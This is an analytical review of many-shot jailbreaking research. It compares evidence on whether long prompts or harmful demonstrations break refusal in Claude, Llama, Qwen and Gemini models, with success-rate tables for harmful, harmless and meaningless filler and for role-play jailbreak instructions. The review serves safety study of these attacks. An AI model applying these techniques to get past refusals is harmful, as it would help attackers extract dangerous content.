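The most direct evidence in the experiments against length alone comes from two prompts with equal numbers of harmful demonstrations, only one of which worked. The other failed because it combined discrimination demonstrations with deceptive requests. Discrimination demonstrations could jailbreak the model, since Claude 2.0 complied with 67.6% of discriminatory requests after 205 shots in the standard attack. Deceptive requests were not unusually hard either, with a rate of 72.7%.

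Anil and colleagues matched the number of shots and not the number of tokens, so context length could still explain the failure if the discrimination shots were much shorter than the others. Deceptive requests succeeded 18.4% of the time with 32 matching shots. If only tokens mattered, 128 discrimination shots should have done at least as well unless each was less than a quarter as long as a matching shot. The sample discrimination answer in the appendix is more than 100 words long, much like the samples from the other categories.

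The log-odds model can explain the pattern if the discrimination shots are evidence only that the assistant is bigoted, not that it answers every request. Anil and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the shots matters, and speculate that a long and varied enough prompt might get the language model to answer any request.

When Anil and colleagues repeated the mixed condition for all four categories, the attack was somewhat less effective in most of them, although success still rose steadily with the number of shots. Deception, the example in the main text, was therefore a favourable case. The reduced effectiveness counts against length as the sole cause, because if only length mattered, off-topic shots would work as well as matching ones.

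They report the single-topic condition for only one pair of categories on one model, so the complete failure may not be typical. The HarmBench experiment suggests a milder effect. Shots from the same category as the target request raised the success rate, mainly when there were few of them, but the team concluded that matching the category was not decisive. HarmBench has so few requests per category that they had to repeat some in the prompt, which might have made the matching shots less effective. Kim and colleagues later also varied the topic of the shots, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and still concluded that length was the main factor.

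### The law on a smaller model

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B. They used three datasets of harmful questions and one of insults, which they built from Anil and colleagues' data. They measured the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer at every even number of shots up to 48, with 100 target requests per dataset. Each prompt added new shots to those in the previous one, so differences between prompts came from the added shots and not from a fresh random selection.

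Two judge models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, also rated the answers as appropriate or not. With no shots, they rated 1% to 8% of the answers inappropriate. Four shots barely changed that rate for the harmful questions but raised it to 42% in the insult test. With the most shots (28 for one dataset and 48 for the rest), the rate was 21% to 46% for the harmful questions and 96% to 97% in the insult test.

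All these prompts fitted into 8,192 tokens, which Ackerman and Panickssery give as the model's whole context window, although Kim and colleagues ran prompts more than fifteen times as long on it. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve might change shape beyond 48 shots. The number of tokens can't explain why their results clash with the near-zero success rate Kim and colleagues found on the same model, because Kim and colleagues recorded no successes at 32 shots, which come to about 7,900 tokens.

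The replication gave weaker support to the claim about formatting. With made-up role labels, the slope on the insults dataset was −0.013, the same as with the model's own labels. On the three datasets of harmful questions, the made-up labels made the slope significantly flatter. Anil and colleagues had tested their format changes only on insults, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model this small has trouble interpreting unfamiliar labels, and that a larger one would resist less. That is plausible, and if they are right, the slope depends on whether the model can read the demonstrations as a conversation, which is further evidence that it is learning from them.

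### The missing comparison

None of these experiments replaces the harmful shots with harmless text of the same length. The topic test comes closest, but it swaps one kind of harmful demonstration for another. It can show that the type of harm matters, but not how much the same number of tokens would have weakened refusal without any harmful content, so part of the 72.7% success rate on deceptive requests could be due to length.

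Anil and colleagues wrote prompts that they could have used for this comparison. The prompts, written to train a model to resist the attack, had up to ten shots and covered every combination of harmless and harmful questions, answers and target requests. One combination was a series of ordinary questions with helpful answers, followed by a harmful request, and they trained the model to respond to it safely. However, they tested only four combinations, in which the target request was always of the same type as the questions in the shots, so they did not measure how likely a harmful answer became after a series of harmless exchanges.

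Even that test would have stopped at 30 shots, the most they used in this experiment, and 30 shots probably contain too few tokens to reveal an effect of length. Kim and colleagues made the comparison at full length a year later and found cases in which harmful exchanges failed while harmless ones and dummy text succeeded.

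## Number of tokens, number of shots and topic, varied separately

Kim and colleagues presented the main study behind the length explanation at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. Their evidence comes from prompts of harmless and meaningless text, and from experiments in which every shot was harmful and they varied the number of tokens, the number of shots or the topic.

Kim and colleagues ran most of their tests on six open models: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 72B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. All six accept about 128,000 tokens. Each prompt opened with the ordinary instruction, the role-play instruction or the jailbreak text. They doubled the number of shots from one condition to the next and set the temperature to 0, so the models always chose the most probable next token.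 They repeated each condition five times, with the shots in a different order each time, and GPT-4o judged the answers to the 50 target requests.

The error bars in their graphs reflect only these repeats. They leave out the uncertainty from using 50 requests, which is about seven percentage points for a success rate near 50%. They also leave out variation from the choice of shots, which can be large. When Kim and colleagues tested individual harmful exchanges on Llama-3.1-70B, one exchange raised success to 32% on average, with a standard deviation of 31 points across runs. In the main experiment, the one-shot condition had a standard deviation of less than 4 points, probably because every run used the same exchange.

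### Success by length under three instructions

The table shows the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-70B as the number of harmful shots rises, at roughly 250 tokens per shot.

| Shots | Approximate tokens | Ordinary instruction | Role-play instruction | Jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 3% | 87% |
| 1 | 250 | 0% | 44% | 91% |
| 2 | 500 | 0% | 49% | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0% | 33% | 73% |
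| 8 | 2,000 | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| 32 | 8,000 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 128 | 32,000 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 256 | 64,000 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 78% | 88% | 78% |

Kim and colleagues describe an early peak in jailbreak success at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, a decline, and a rebound near the maximum length. The peak and the decline appear only with the two instructions that encourage harmful answers. Under the ordinary instruction, no model exceeded 2% success with 1 to 64 shots.

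The decline is odd on either explanation, because adding harmful exchanges made a working jailbreak fail. The jailbreak text succeeded on 87% of requests by itself and on 2% with 32 harmful shots added. Against Qwen2.5-7B, its success rate fell from 97% with no shots to 0% with 64. This is likely because the instruction is at the start of the prompt, so each shot puts more text between it and the target request. Long contexts may dilute a jailbreak instruction just as they are supposed to dilute the request. The table is consistent with this, since the three instructions give almost the same results from 32 shots onward. Much of the curve that Kim and colleagues attribute to length may therefore reflect the instruction losing its effect.

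The rebound does not depend on the instruction, but it does depend on the model. These are the success rates with 512 harmful shots, when the prompt nearly fills the context window:

| Model | Ordinary instruction | Role-play instruction | Jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22% | 14% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
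| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 88% | 78% |

The most vulnerable Qwen model is the smallest, but the most vulnerable Llama model is the largest. If 128,000 tokens were enough to defeat refusal, the two small Llama models should have failed too. The effect of length must therefore depend on something else that differs between models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that vulnerability depends more on the model's properties than on the attack's.

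### Whether the curve fits steady dilution

If longer prompts steadily dilute attention to the request, the attack's success rate should never fall as the prompt grows. The results under the ordinary instruction can be made to fit this prediction. In the earlier toy model, doubling the prompt from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens roughly halves the request's share of attention, and the model could abruptly stop refusing if that share fell below a threshold.

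The log-odds model fits the same results about as well. On Llama-3.1-70B, success rose from 4% to 78% between 256 and 512 shots, a gain of 4.4 in log-odds, or about 0.017 per shot. Extrapolating back to zero shots at that rate gives log-odds of −7.6, a success probability of 0.05%, consistent with the lack of successes there. The fit is poorer at 128 shots, where the model predicts less than 1% success but 3 of 50 requests succeeded. This curve is therefore not enough to distinguish the explanations.

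The rebound may also not be a gradual effect of length. It happens in the last doubling before the context window runs out, and there are no measurements between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can read far longer prompts. The attack's success rate on it stayed between 20% and 46% from 1 to 512 harmful shots, with no jump at the end. This would fit a jump caused by nearing the window's limit rather than by the number of tokens as such, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one model with an unusually high starting rate (14%).

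*When Refusals Fail* (2025) also tested longer contexts by adding padding to the prompts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Refusal rates shifted unpredictably with the amount of padding, and for some models they rose significantly. Task performance had dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models with context windows of more than a million.

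It is also unclear whether the Qwen models were set up correctly. Kim and colleagues used YaRN, which adjusts how a model represents token positions so that it can read longer texts than those it trained on. They give an original length of 131,072 tokens and a scaling factor of 4. Downtown-Case, in the Hugging Face forum thread *Clarifications on how to use YaRN*, quotes Qwen's documentation as giving the same factor but an original length of 32,768. A wrong setting could impair a model at the lengths where Qwen2.5-7B failed. However, Downtown-Case also noticed that the standard software seemed to ignore this value, so the difference may have had no effect.

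A model that has trouble with a very long prompt might also produce text that only looks compliant. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, warn that a degraded model can echo harmful text from the shots without answering the request, and that a judge looking only for harmful content will count this as a success. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, found another kind of false success in Qwen2.5-7B. After 128 harmful shots, 35% of its answers to AdvBench requests contained no stock refusal phrase, but a judge model rated only 11% as harmful. The model often wrote something harmless and loosely related to the request.

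Kim and colleagues may have counted such answers towards the 92% on Qwen2.5-7B, because their judge's instructions treated acceptance as a sign of harm. The judge was 96% accurate on 500 question-and-answer pairs from public datasets, but those pairs are unlikely to include the kind of text a model writes at the end of a 128,000-token prompt. Scoring how specific and relevant each answer was would have shown whether such answers were counted.

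### The same number of tokens with more or fewer shots

To separate the effect of token count from that of shot count, Kim and colleagues built three sets of harmful exchanges that each fill about 128,000 tokens. The sets contain 128 shots of roughly 1,000 tokens, 512 shots of roughly 250, and 2,048 shots of roughly 64. They report that context length mainly determines the pattern of success, and that shot density affects only when success begins to decline.

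The detailed results for Llama-3.1-70B, under the role-play instruction, support this at the end of the window and not before it. The rows are lined up by approximate context length:

| Approximate tokens | 128-shot set | 512-shot set | 2,048-shot set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 34% | 73% |
| 2,000 | 61% | 4% | 62% |
| 4,000 | 8% | 0% | 46% |
| 8,000 | 6% | 2% | 68% |
| 16,000 | 2% | 1% | 54% |
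| 32,000 | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| 64,000 | 3% | 4% | 31% |
| 128,000 | 88% | 85% | 80% |

Near 128,000 tokens, success rates differ by no more than sampling error, even though the number of shots varies by a factor of 16. This is the best evidence in these experiments for the length explanation. The content explanation can account for this result only if a shot's weight as evidence grows in proportion to its length, which seems possible but a little ad hoc.

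Near 8,000 tokens, the rates are 6%, 2% and 68%. Out of 50 requests, these are about 3, 1 and 34 successes, so the densest set's lead is far too large to be sampling error. That set stays well ahead from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the claim that density only shifts the start of the decline does not hold for this model. The densest set fits the content explanation's prediction that more, shorter shots would do better in the same space. The other two sets do not, because the set with 512 shots does no better than the one with 128, and does much worse at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

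The number of shots does not predict success either. With 128 shots, the jailbreak succeeds 88% of the time when the shots are long, 4% when they are medium-length and 68% when they are short.

Kim and colleagues refer to 2,048 shots for their densest set in their text and results, but their dataset statistics list 1,024 shots with an average of 123 tokens. If the statistics are right, 8,000 tokens would correspond to 64 shots and a success rate of 46%, which is still far above the other two sets. The count of 2,048 fits better, although that many shots of 123 tokens would take up twice the context window. With 1,024 shots, the success rate near 128,000 tokens would be 31%, and the three sets would no longer agree.

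Two other models had smaller gaps of the same kind. Near 8,000 tokens, the success rate on Qwen2.5-14B was 4% with the longest shots and 30% to 34% with the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 22% with the shortest shots and at most 2% with the others. On the remaining three models, it was at most 4% in every case, so any effect of density was too small to see.

These results don't prove that density made the short shots effective. The three sets contain different exchanges, because Kim and colleagues chose them by length from a pool of seven public datasets. Short harmful answers probably come from different datasets than long ones, and may be blunter. A prompt of very short answers may also lead the model to reply briefly, and a judge that checks for acceptance could count a brief "yes, here is how" as harmful even if little follows. A cleaner test would shorten the same exchanges to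 different lengths.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta fine-tuned its models on examples of safe behaviour following unsafe demonstrations, and that this largely neutralised attacks with as many as 256 shots. In the density results, Llama-3.1-70B's refusals broke down between 256 and 512 medium-length shots, as would be expected if the attack had exceeded the range covered by the training. But with long shots, they broke down between 64 and 128. If the attacks did exceed that range, its limit was a number of tokens rather than a number of shots. This is consistent with the idea that refusal fails at unfamiliar lengths, although Llama-3.1-8B's refusals never broke down.

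### Six sets of shots on a single topic

Kim and colleagues also built six sets that each cover one kind of harm, with between 804 and 1,022 shots and about 125,000 tokens per set. The table shows the success rates at full length on the three models that were clearly vulnerable at that length, with the mixed set of 512 shots for comparison. On the other three models, no topic had a success rate above 8%.

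| Topic of the shots | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 89% | 57% | 78% |
| Criminal activities | 84% | 63% | 100% |
| Cybersecurity | 96% | 68% | 98% |
| Discrimination | 73% | 32% | 43% |
| Privacy | 85% | 64% | 89% |
| Psychological harm | 46% | 72% | 99% |
| Mixed topics | 87% | 14% | 85% |

The paper found no consistent advantage for any topic, and its table supports this. Shots about psychological harm, for instance, were the most effective on Qwen2.5-14B and the least effective on Qwen2.5-7B. The paper also says that topic has limited influence, which is harder to accept because success on Llama-3.1-70B ranges from 43% to 100% across topics at the same length.

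The differences were even larger at shorter lengths. With 256 shots on one topic (31,000 to 40,000 tokens), the success rate on Llama-3.2-3B was 100% for privacy shots, 89% for discrimination shots and 32% for shots about criminal activities. Mixed shots of about the same total length reached at most 6%. With all the available shots, all of these rates were 0%. On the same model, four privacy shots succeeded on 84% of requests and eight succeeded on none. Neither smooth dilution nor smoothly accumulating evidence can produce jumps like these. The model seems instead to be reacting to particular exchanges, which reordering the shots would not reveal.

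Shots from many categories overlap less, so the redundancy penalty in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* suggests that the mixed set should also have done better than it did. On Qwen2.5-14B, every single-topic set beat the mixed one by at least 18 points. This is not a fair test of variety, though, because the sets also differ in shot density and in the source of their exchanges. Ma and colleagues searched for the best mixture of topics and found that using several still helped, but that some topics were worth using more often than others.

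### Which topic, and whether it matches the request

The topic of the shots can matter in two ways. Shots about one kind of harm may be more persuasive than shots about another, whatever the target request, or shots may work only when they concern the same kind of harm as the request. Kim and colleagues tested the first possibility. They sent the same 50 requests after every set of shots and reported one average for each set, so their results do not show how privacy shots affected privacy requests. Their finding that no topic worked best does not contradict the earlier experiment, which tested the second possibility and found that discrimination shots failed to elicit answers to deceptive requests.

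The averages still give some evidence about matching. On Llama-3.1-70B, the sets of shots about criminal activities, cybersecurity and psychological harm each succeeded on at least 98% of the requests. A request falls under only one of these topics, so at least two of the sets must have worked mostly on requests they did not match. So at 125,000 tokens, a narrow set of shots can jailbreak this model on unrelated subjects. Anil and colleagues failed to jailbreak Claude 2.0 with narrow, mismatched shots, but their prompts were much shorter.

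Both explanations fit this. Hundreds of shots on one topic may eventually lead a model to infer that the assistant answers everything, or 125,000 tokens may weaken refusal of any request. The results for discrimination shots fit the content explanation slightly better, because these shots were the least effective set on two of the three vulnerable models and are the kind that failed against Claude 2.0. Both results make sense if such shots indicate only that the assistant is bigoted.

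### Public shots and newly written ones

Kim and colleagues suggest the source of the shots as another reason for their disagreement with Anil and colleagues. Kim and colleagues took their shots from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues used newly written ones. If the attack works by showing a model harmful patterns it has not seen before, public examples would be weaker, because a developer could easily have used the same datasets in safety training. Kim and colleagues add that the attack would then be less practical, since an attacker would need a large supply of new harmful text.

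The public shots that Kim and colleagues used barely affected Llama-3.1-8B. With 64 harmful shots, the success rate was 0% at every shot density, whether the shots took up about 4,000 tokens or about 64,000. Ma and colleagues attacked the same model with exchanges that uncensored models had written for the purpose, and success on 520 AdvBench requests rose from 0.6% without shots to 32% with 32 shots and 45% with 64. Prompt length can hardly explain the difference, since the public shots failed across the whole range of lengths.

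The scoring explains only part of it. Ma and colleagues tried each request three times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked, so a rate of 45% still means that at least 15% of individual attempts succeeded. Orgad and colleagues adapted the same attack and used a stricter scorer, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and specificity. On 400 requests, Llama-3.1-8B's average score, again taking the best of three attempts, rose from 0.08 without shots to 0.46 with 128. Dai and Patel, who used shots from a model stripped of its refusals, also found that Llama-3.1-8B complied more as the share of harmful shots grew.

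Success in these studies does not keep rising with more shots. Ma and colleagues saw it fall from 45% at 64 shots to 42% at 128, and suggest that small models retain less of a long context or that safety training had targeted particular numbers of shots. With 520 requests, a three-point drop may also be due to chance. It is much smaller than the fall to zero that Kim and colleagues recorded.

The source of the shots probably isn't the whole explanation, however. For the single-topic sets, Kim and colleagues added questions from five more public datasets and had an uncensored model write the answers. These sets therefore contained some new harmful text, but none succeeded on more than about 15% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B at any length. The questions may also have to be new, or the plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels may have weakened the attack regardless of what the shots contained. Testing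 both collections of shots in the same format, at the same length and on the same model would distinguish these possibilities.

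## Harmless, repeated and meaningless shots

If a long prompt works because of its length, the text that fills it should hardly matter. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the varied harmful shots with seven alternatives. These tests are the main support for their claim that an attacker needs no harmful content. They ran all seven on the same six open models and 50 target requests as before, always with the role-play instruction.

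Two of the fillings were varied sets of exchanges. One used harmless shots from OpenOrca, a public dataset for training models to follow instructions, and the other used an equal mix of harmful and harmless shots. Two more each repeated a single shot throughout the prompt, one harmful and the other harmless. The rest were Lorem Ipsum formatted as exchanges, Lorem Ipsum as prose, and the Paul Graham essays.

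The two repeated sets are harder to interpret than the rest. Kim and colleagues list five exchanges of each kind and apparently used a different one in each of their five runs. They say they built every set to reach 128,000 tokens, but they give no totals for the repeated ones. One of the harmless exchanges is an algebra problem, which usually has a short answer, so 512 copies of it may have fallen far short of that length.

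### Success at full length

The table shows attack success rates with 512 shots or about 128,000 tokens of prose. The top row gives the rate for the role-play instruction alone.

| What fills the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Varied harmful shots | 87% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
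| Half harmful, half harmless | 50% | 1% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Varied harmless shots | 71% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| One harmful shot, repeated | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 79% |
| One harmless shot, repeated | 8% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 85% |
| Lorem Ipsum exchanges | 10% | 12% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 76% |
| Lorem Ipsum prose | 18% | 27% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 95% |
| Essays | 68% | 16% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 15% |

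The Llama-3.1-70B column is the best evidence for length. Lorem Ipsum prose contains no questions, answers or compliance, so it should have had no effect if content were the cause, yet it had a higher success rate than the harmful shots. Most of these successes appeared suddenly in the last doubling of the prompt, from 256 to 512 shots. Success rose from 0% to 76% with Lorem Ipsum exchanges and from 21% to 85% with one repeated harmless shot. The varied harmful shots had made the same jump. Something about a nearly full context window seems to weaken this model's refusals whether or not the text is harmful.

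Even on this model, the kind of text made a large difference. The rate did not rise with the essays (17% at 64,000 tokens and 15% at 128,000), and it reached only 33% with the varied harmless shots. These sets are almost equal in length, so length alone should have produced similar rates.

On Qwen2.5-7B, essays succeeded on 68% of requests and Lorem Ipsum on 18%, the reverse of their order on Llama-3.1-70B. Varied, meaningful text worked on Qwen2.5-7B whether or not it was harmful, while Lorem Ipsum and repeated shots stayed close to the starting rate of 10%. The essays are a problem for the strict content explanation because they show no assistant complying with anything. They fit the interference idea better, since essays on many subjects would activate more features than one exchange copied 512 times. But interference would then predict the same order on Llama-3.1-70B, where essays were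 the weakest filling and repeated shots were among the strongest.

Results on the other four models give almost no evidence that length causes jailbreak success. At full length, no filling produced a success rate above 13% on Qwen2.5-72B or the two smaller Llama models. On Qwen2.5-14B, the instruction alone reached 36%, and filling the context window lowered this to 27% at best.

### The Gemini results

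Kim and colleagues also tried three of the substitutes on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the instruction alone succeeded on about 14% of requests. The success rate was 31% with 512 varied harmful shots, 3% with 512 copies of one harmless shot, and 1% with either 512 copies of one harmful shot or the longest run of essays.

This result favors the content explanation. Only the varied harmful shots kept success above the starting rate, whereas one harmful shot copied 512 times did not, which fits the idea that copies add little new evidence. The prompts were also far below Gemini's context limit, so Gemini is a cleaner test of length itself than Llama-3.1-70B.

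However, Kim and colleagues did not give Gemini Lorem Ipsum or varied harmless shots. Length can't be ruled out as a cause at shorter sizes either, since the essays peaked at 49% on Gemini, slightly above the 46% peak for varied harmful shots.

### Peaks at shorter lengths

Much of the case for harmless and meaningless text comes from shorter prompts. The next table gives each filling's highest success rate at any size, with the approximate number of tokens it took up at that point in brackets. For the repeated shots, the brackets give the number of copies instead.

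| What fills the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful shots | 87% (128,000) | 79% (250) | 26% (500) | 36% (500) | 10% (500) | 85% (128,000) |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 50% (128,000) | 72% (500) | 20% (500) | 36% (500) | 28% (500) | 93% (500) |
| Varied harmless shots | 71% (128,000) | 59% (500) | 26% (2,000) | 32% (1,000) | 22% (2,000) | 90% (500) |
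| One harmful shot, repeated | 21% (×4) | 60% (×1) | 6% (×1) | 27% (×64) | 33% (×32) | 79% (×512) |
| One harmless shot, repeated | 13% (×8) | 61% (×2) | 8% (×1) | 27% (×4) | 36% (×16) | 85% (×512) |
| Lorem Ipsum exchanges | 23% (500) | 79% (4,000) | 19% (250) | 27% (1,000) | 40% (2,000) | 76% (128,000) |
| Lorem Ipsum prose | 18% (128,000) | 85% (4,000) | 7% (128,000) | 34% (2,000) | 42% (16,000) | 95% (128,000) |
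| Essays | 68% (128,000) | 42% (4,000) | 29% (8,000) | 32% (2,000) | 44% (8,000) | 91% (8,000) |

Each peak in the table is the highest of eight to ten noisy measurements, so it overstates the success rate for every condition, but this can't explain a gap as large as the one on Llama-3.1-8B. Varied harmful shots never succeeded on more than 10% of requests, whereas repeated harmless shots, mock Latin and essays all reached between 36% and 44%. If harmful demonstrations were necessary, none of those fillings should have worked better than the harmful shots.

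Yet these peaks come at modest lengths. Llama-3.1-8B was most vulnerable with 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of filler, at most an eighth of its context window, and at full length no filler succeeded on more than 5% of requests. Kim and colleagues describe such peaks as weak points at particular lengths, and report that they typically come at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens for prose and 500 to 1,000 for exchanges. That description fits the curves reasonably well, but it doesn't mean that longer prompts are more dangerous, and the attention model doesn't explain why attacks succeed less often beyond the peak.

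The fillings also diverge when the length is the same. With 8,000 tokens, or 32 shots, the success rates on Llama-3.1-8B were:

- essays, 44%
- one harmless shot repeated, 36%
- one harmful shot repeated, 33%
- Lorem Ipsum exchanges, 28%
- Lorem Ipsum prose, 21%
- varied harmless shots, 6%
- half and half, 2%
- varied harmful shots, 0%

A single harmless shot of around 250 tokens raised success on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%. A single harmful shot raised it to 47%, and a single Lorem Ipsum exchange of the same size raised it only to 5%. Length can't have caused the jump to 83%, because the Lorem Ipsum exchange was just as long. The more likely cause is that the model read a jailbreak instruction and then saw an assistant keep answering. This is the looser version of the content explanation, in which any example of helpfulness teaches a general habit of compliance. The five single harmless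 shots in the repetition test averaged 66%, so the result held across different exchanges.

Kim and colleagues write that harmless shots consistently beat harmful ones on the Llama models at every context length, but the paper's detailed figures contradict this. On Llama-3.1-70B at full context length, harmless shots succeeded on 33% of requests and harmful shots on 85%. On Llama-3.2-3B, two harmless shots succeeded on 10% of requests and two harmful shots on 36%. The claim is closer to correct at middle context lengths.

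### Why harmful shots can do worse than harmless ones

In the middle of the range, the harmful shots seem to do active damage to the attack. These are the rates on Llama-3.1-70B:

| Shots | Approximate tokens | Varied harmless | Half and half | Varied harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 90% | 93% | 49% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 90% | 29% | 4% |
| 16 | 4,000 | 57% | 7% | 0% |
| 32 | 8,000 | 45% | 2% | 2% |
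| 64 | 16,000 | 33% | 2% | 1% |

With harmless shots, the jailbreak becomes less effective gradually, as expected if the cause were the growing amount of text between the instruction and the request. With harmful shots, its effectiveness collapses within 2,000 tokens. With a mix of the two, it collapses slightly later, so a few harmful exchanges appear to be enough to bring the refusals back.

The obvious explanation is that visibly harmful text triggers refusal by itself. To refuse harmful requests, a model has to recognise them, and a prompt containing sixteen gives it sixteen chances. Zhao and colleagues start from the same premise. Meta's training against this attack would add to the effect, since Meta had no reason to include algebra or mock Latin. Kim and colleagues found that harmful shots worked better than harmless ones on an untuned Llama, which also supports this explanation.

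The Qwen results suggest that training matters more than recognition in general. On Qwen2.5-14B, 64 varied harmful shots succeeded on 28% of requests, compared with 10% for 64 harmless shots. If harmful text always triggered refusals, this model should have shown the Llama pattern too.

The result for the repeated harmful shot is also hard to explain with the simple version of this account. Thirty-two copies of one harmful exchange succeeded on 33% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, while 32 different harmful exchanges succeeded on none, even though both prompts are full of harmful text. Perhaps the model's training taught it to recognise a run of varied harmful questions, which copies of a single exchange don't resemble. Or perhaps some of the copied exchanges were milder, since one of the five listed asks for insults. The standard deviation across the five runs was 18 points, so the choice of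 exchange mattered.

In either case, harmful shots doing worse than harmless ones is weak evidence for the length explanation, because it shows that the model responds to what the shots contain. Filler outperformed the harmful shots on Llama-3.1-8B, but the harmful shots barely worked on that model.

### The role-play instruction as a confound

The harmless, repeated and meaningless shots were tested only under a role-play instruction that is itself a jailbreak, which makes the results much harder to interpret. The instruction tells the model that its safety restrictions are off and that it should answer anything, and asks it to open each reply with a fixed phrase to that effect. Kim and colleagues chose it because it showed all the phases of their curve most clearly. They also ran the harmful shots under an ordinary instruction, but no experiment in the paper combines a harmless instruction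 with harmless text.

So the results could mean that filler weakens refusal, or that it helps a jailbreak instruction work. In the second case, people who paste in long documents for ordinary reasons would not be affected.

The instruction can contribute a lot to the success of harmful shots, since short runs of them almost never worked under the ordinary instruction. The clearest case is the circulating jailbreak text on Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmful shots otherwise looked useless. That text succeeded on 28% of requests without shots, 93% with two harmful shots, and none with 16 or more.

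It seems likely that the same goes for harmless and meaningless text, and that most of the peaks in the second table come from filler and instruction acting together. The model has probably learned to refuse a harmful question that comes immediately after a suspicious instruction, and putting filler between them could make the pairing harder to recognise. Harmless exchanges would also show an assistant that has received the instruction and raised no objection, which might be why one of them had a much larger effect than one exchange of mock Latin.

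The jump at the end of the context window is different, because success with 512 harmful shots hardly depended on the instruction. If mock Latin pushes Llama-3.1-70B into the same state, the jailbreak might well work under an ordinary instruction too. That would be the strongest evidence this design could produce that context length causes the success, and one extra set of runs would test it.

### Filler without a jailbreak instruction

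Some later work, using different materials, puts meaningless text before a harmful request with no jailbreak instruction. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) studied padding tokens, which are blank placeholders that software adds to make several prompts the same length, and which a model should ignore. They made the models process these tokens as real input, to imitate a common programming mistake. They put up to 128 of them before each of 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model mostly refused with fewer than 32, but with 128 the attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests.

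This shows that meaningless text can defeat refusal without an instruction or a demonstration, and that the text doesn't have to be long. A prompt of 128 padding tokens, which is shorter than one of Kim and colleagues' shots, defeated refusal more often than any filling they tried on this model at any size up to 128,000 tokens, though the requests and the judge were different. Models almost never process padding tokens during training, so the effect looks more like a reaction to unfamiliar input than a loss of attention to the request.

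The tested model had not lost all ability to give coherent answers. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to simple questions degraded less than those of older models such as Llama-2-7B, which produced gibberish after 16 padding tokens.

*When Refusals Fail* used far longer filler, adding up to 200,000 random tokens after the task descriptions in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that a model carries out with tools such as a simulated search engine. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's summary, or to about half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout. If length by itself weakened refusal, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate should not have risen.

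Grok's score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its falling refusal rate reflected a general loss of ability and did not make it more useful to an attacker. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved over the same range, which suggests that some of its extra refusals came from confusion rather than caution.

The type of filler mattered here too. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmful tasks was highest with passages of fiction, followed by related Wikipedia articles and then random tokens. A jumble of other task descriptions reduced it most. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found a similar difference in a test of general knowledge. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of questions correctly with no filler, 57.5% after 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% after the same number of tokens of blank space. The effect of filler therefore depends on more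 than its token count, even when the filler is unrelated to the question and safety isn't involved.

These results support the modest claim that refusals can fail without harmful content, but not the claim that length is the primary factor. Dai and Patel also found that harmless shots lowered compliance on Llama-3.1-8B when combined with harmful ones, in direct contrast to Kim and colleagues' results on the same model.

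### What the measurements can bear

Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as their only judge, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that this could bias the results. The judge mainly checked for signs that the model had accepted the request, and the role-play instruction asks the model to begin by announcing that it accepts. A reply that opened this way but continued with something vague or harmless could therefore count as a successful attack. This risk is specific to the role-play instruction, which every filler test used.

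Other recent work has found large disagreements between judges. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five models from different companies judged the same 6,840 attack attempts. The share they rated harmful ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 66.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. According to the paper, single judges report too many successes because they reward replies that begin compliantly. The study counted an attempt as successful only if four of the five judges agreed. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), researchers labelled 500 replies from a small Qwen model by hand. Only 14% of the replies one judge flagged as successful jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge.

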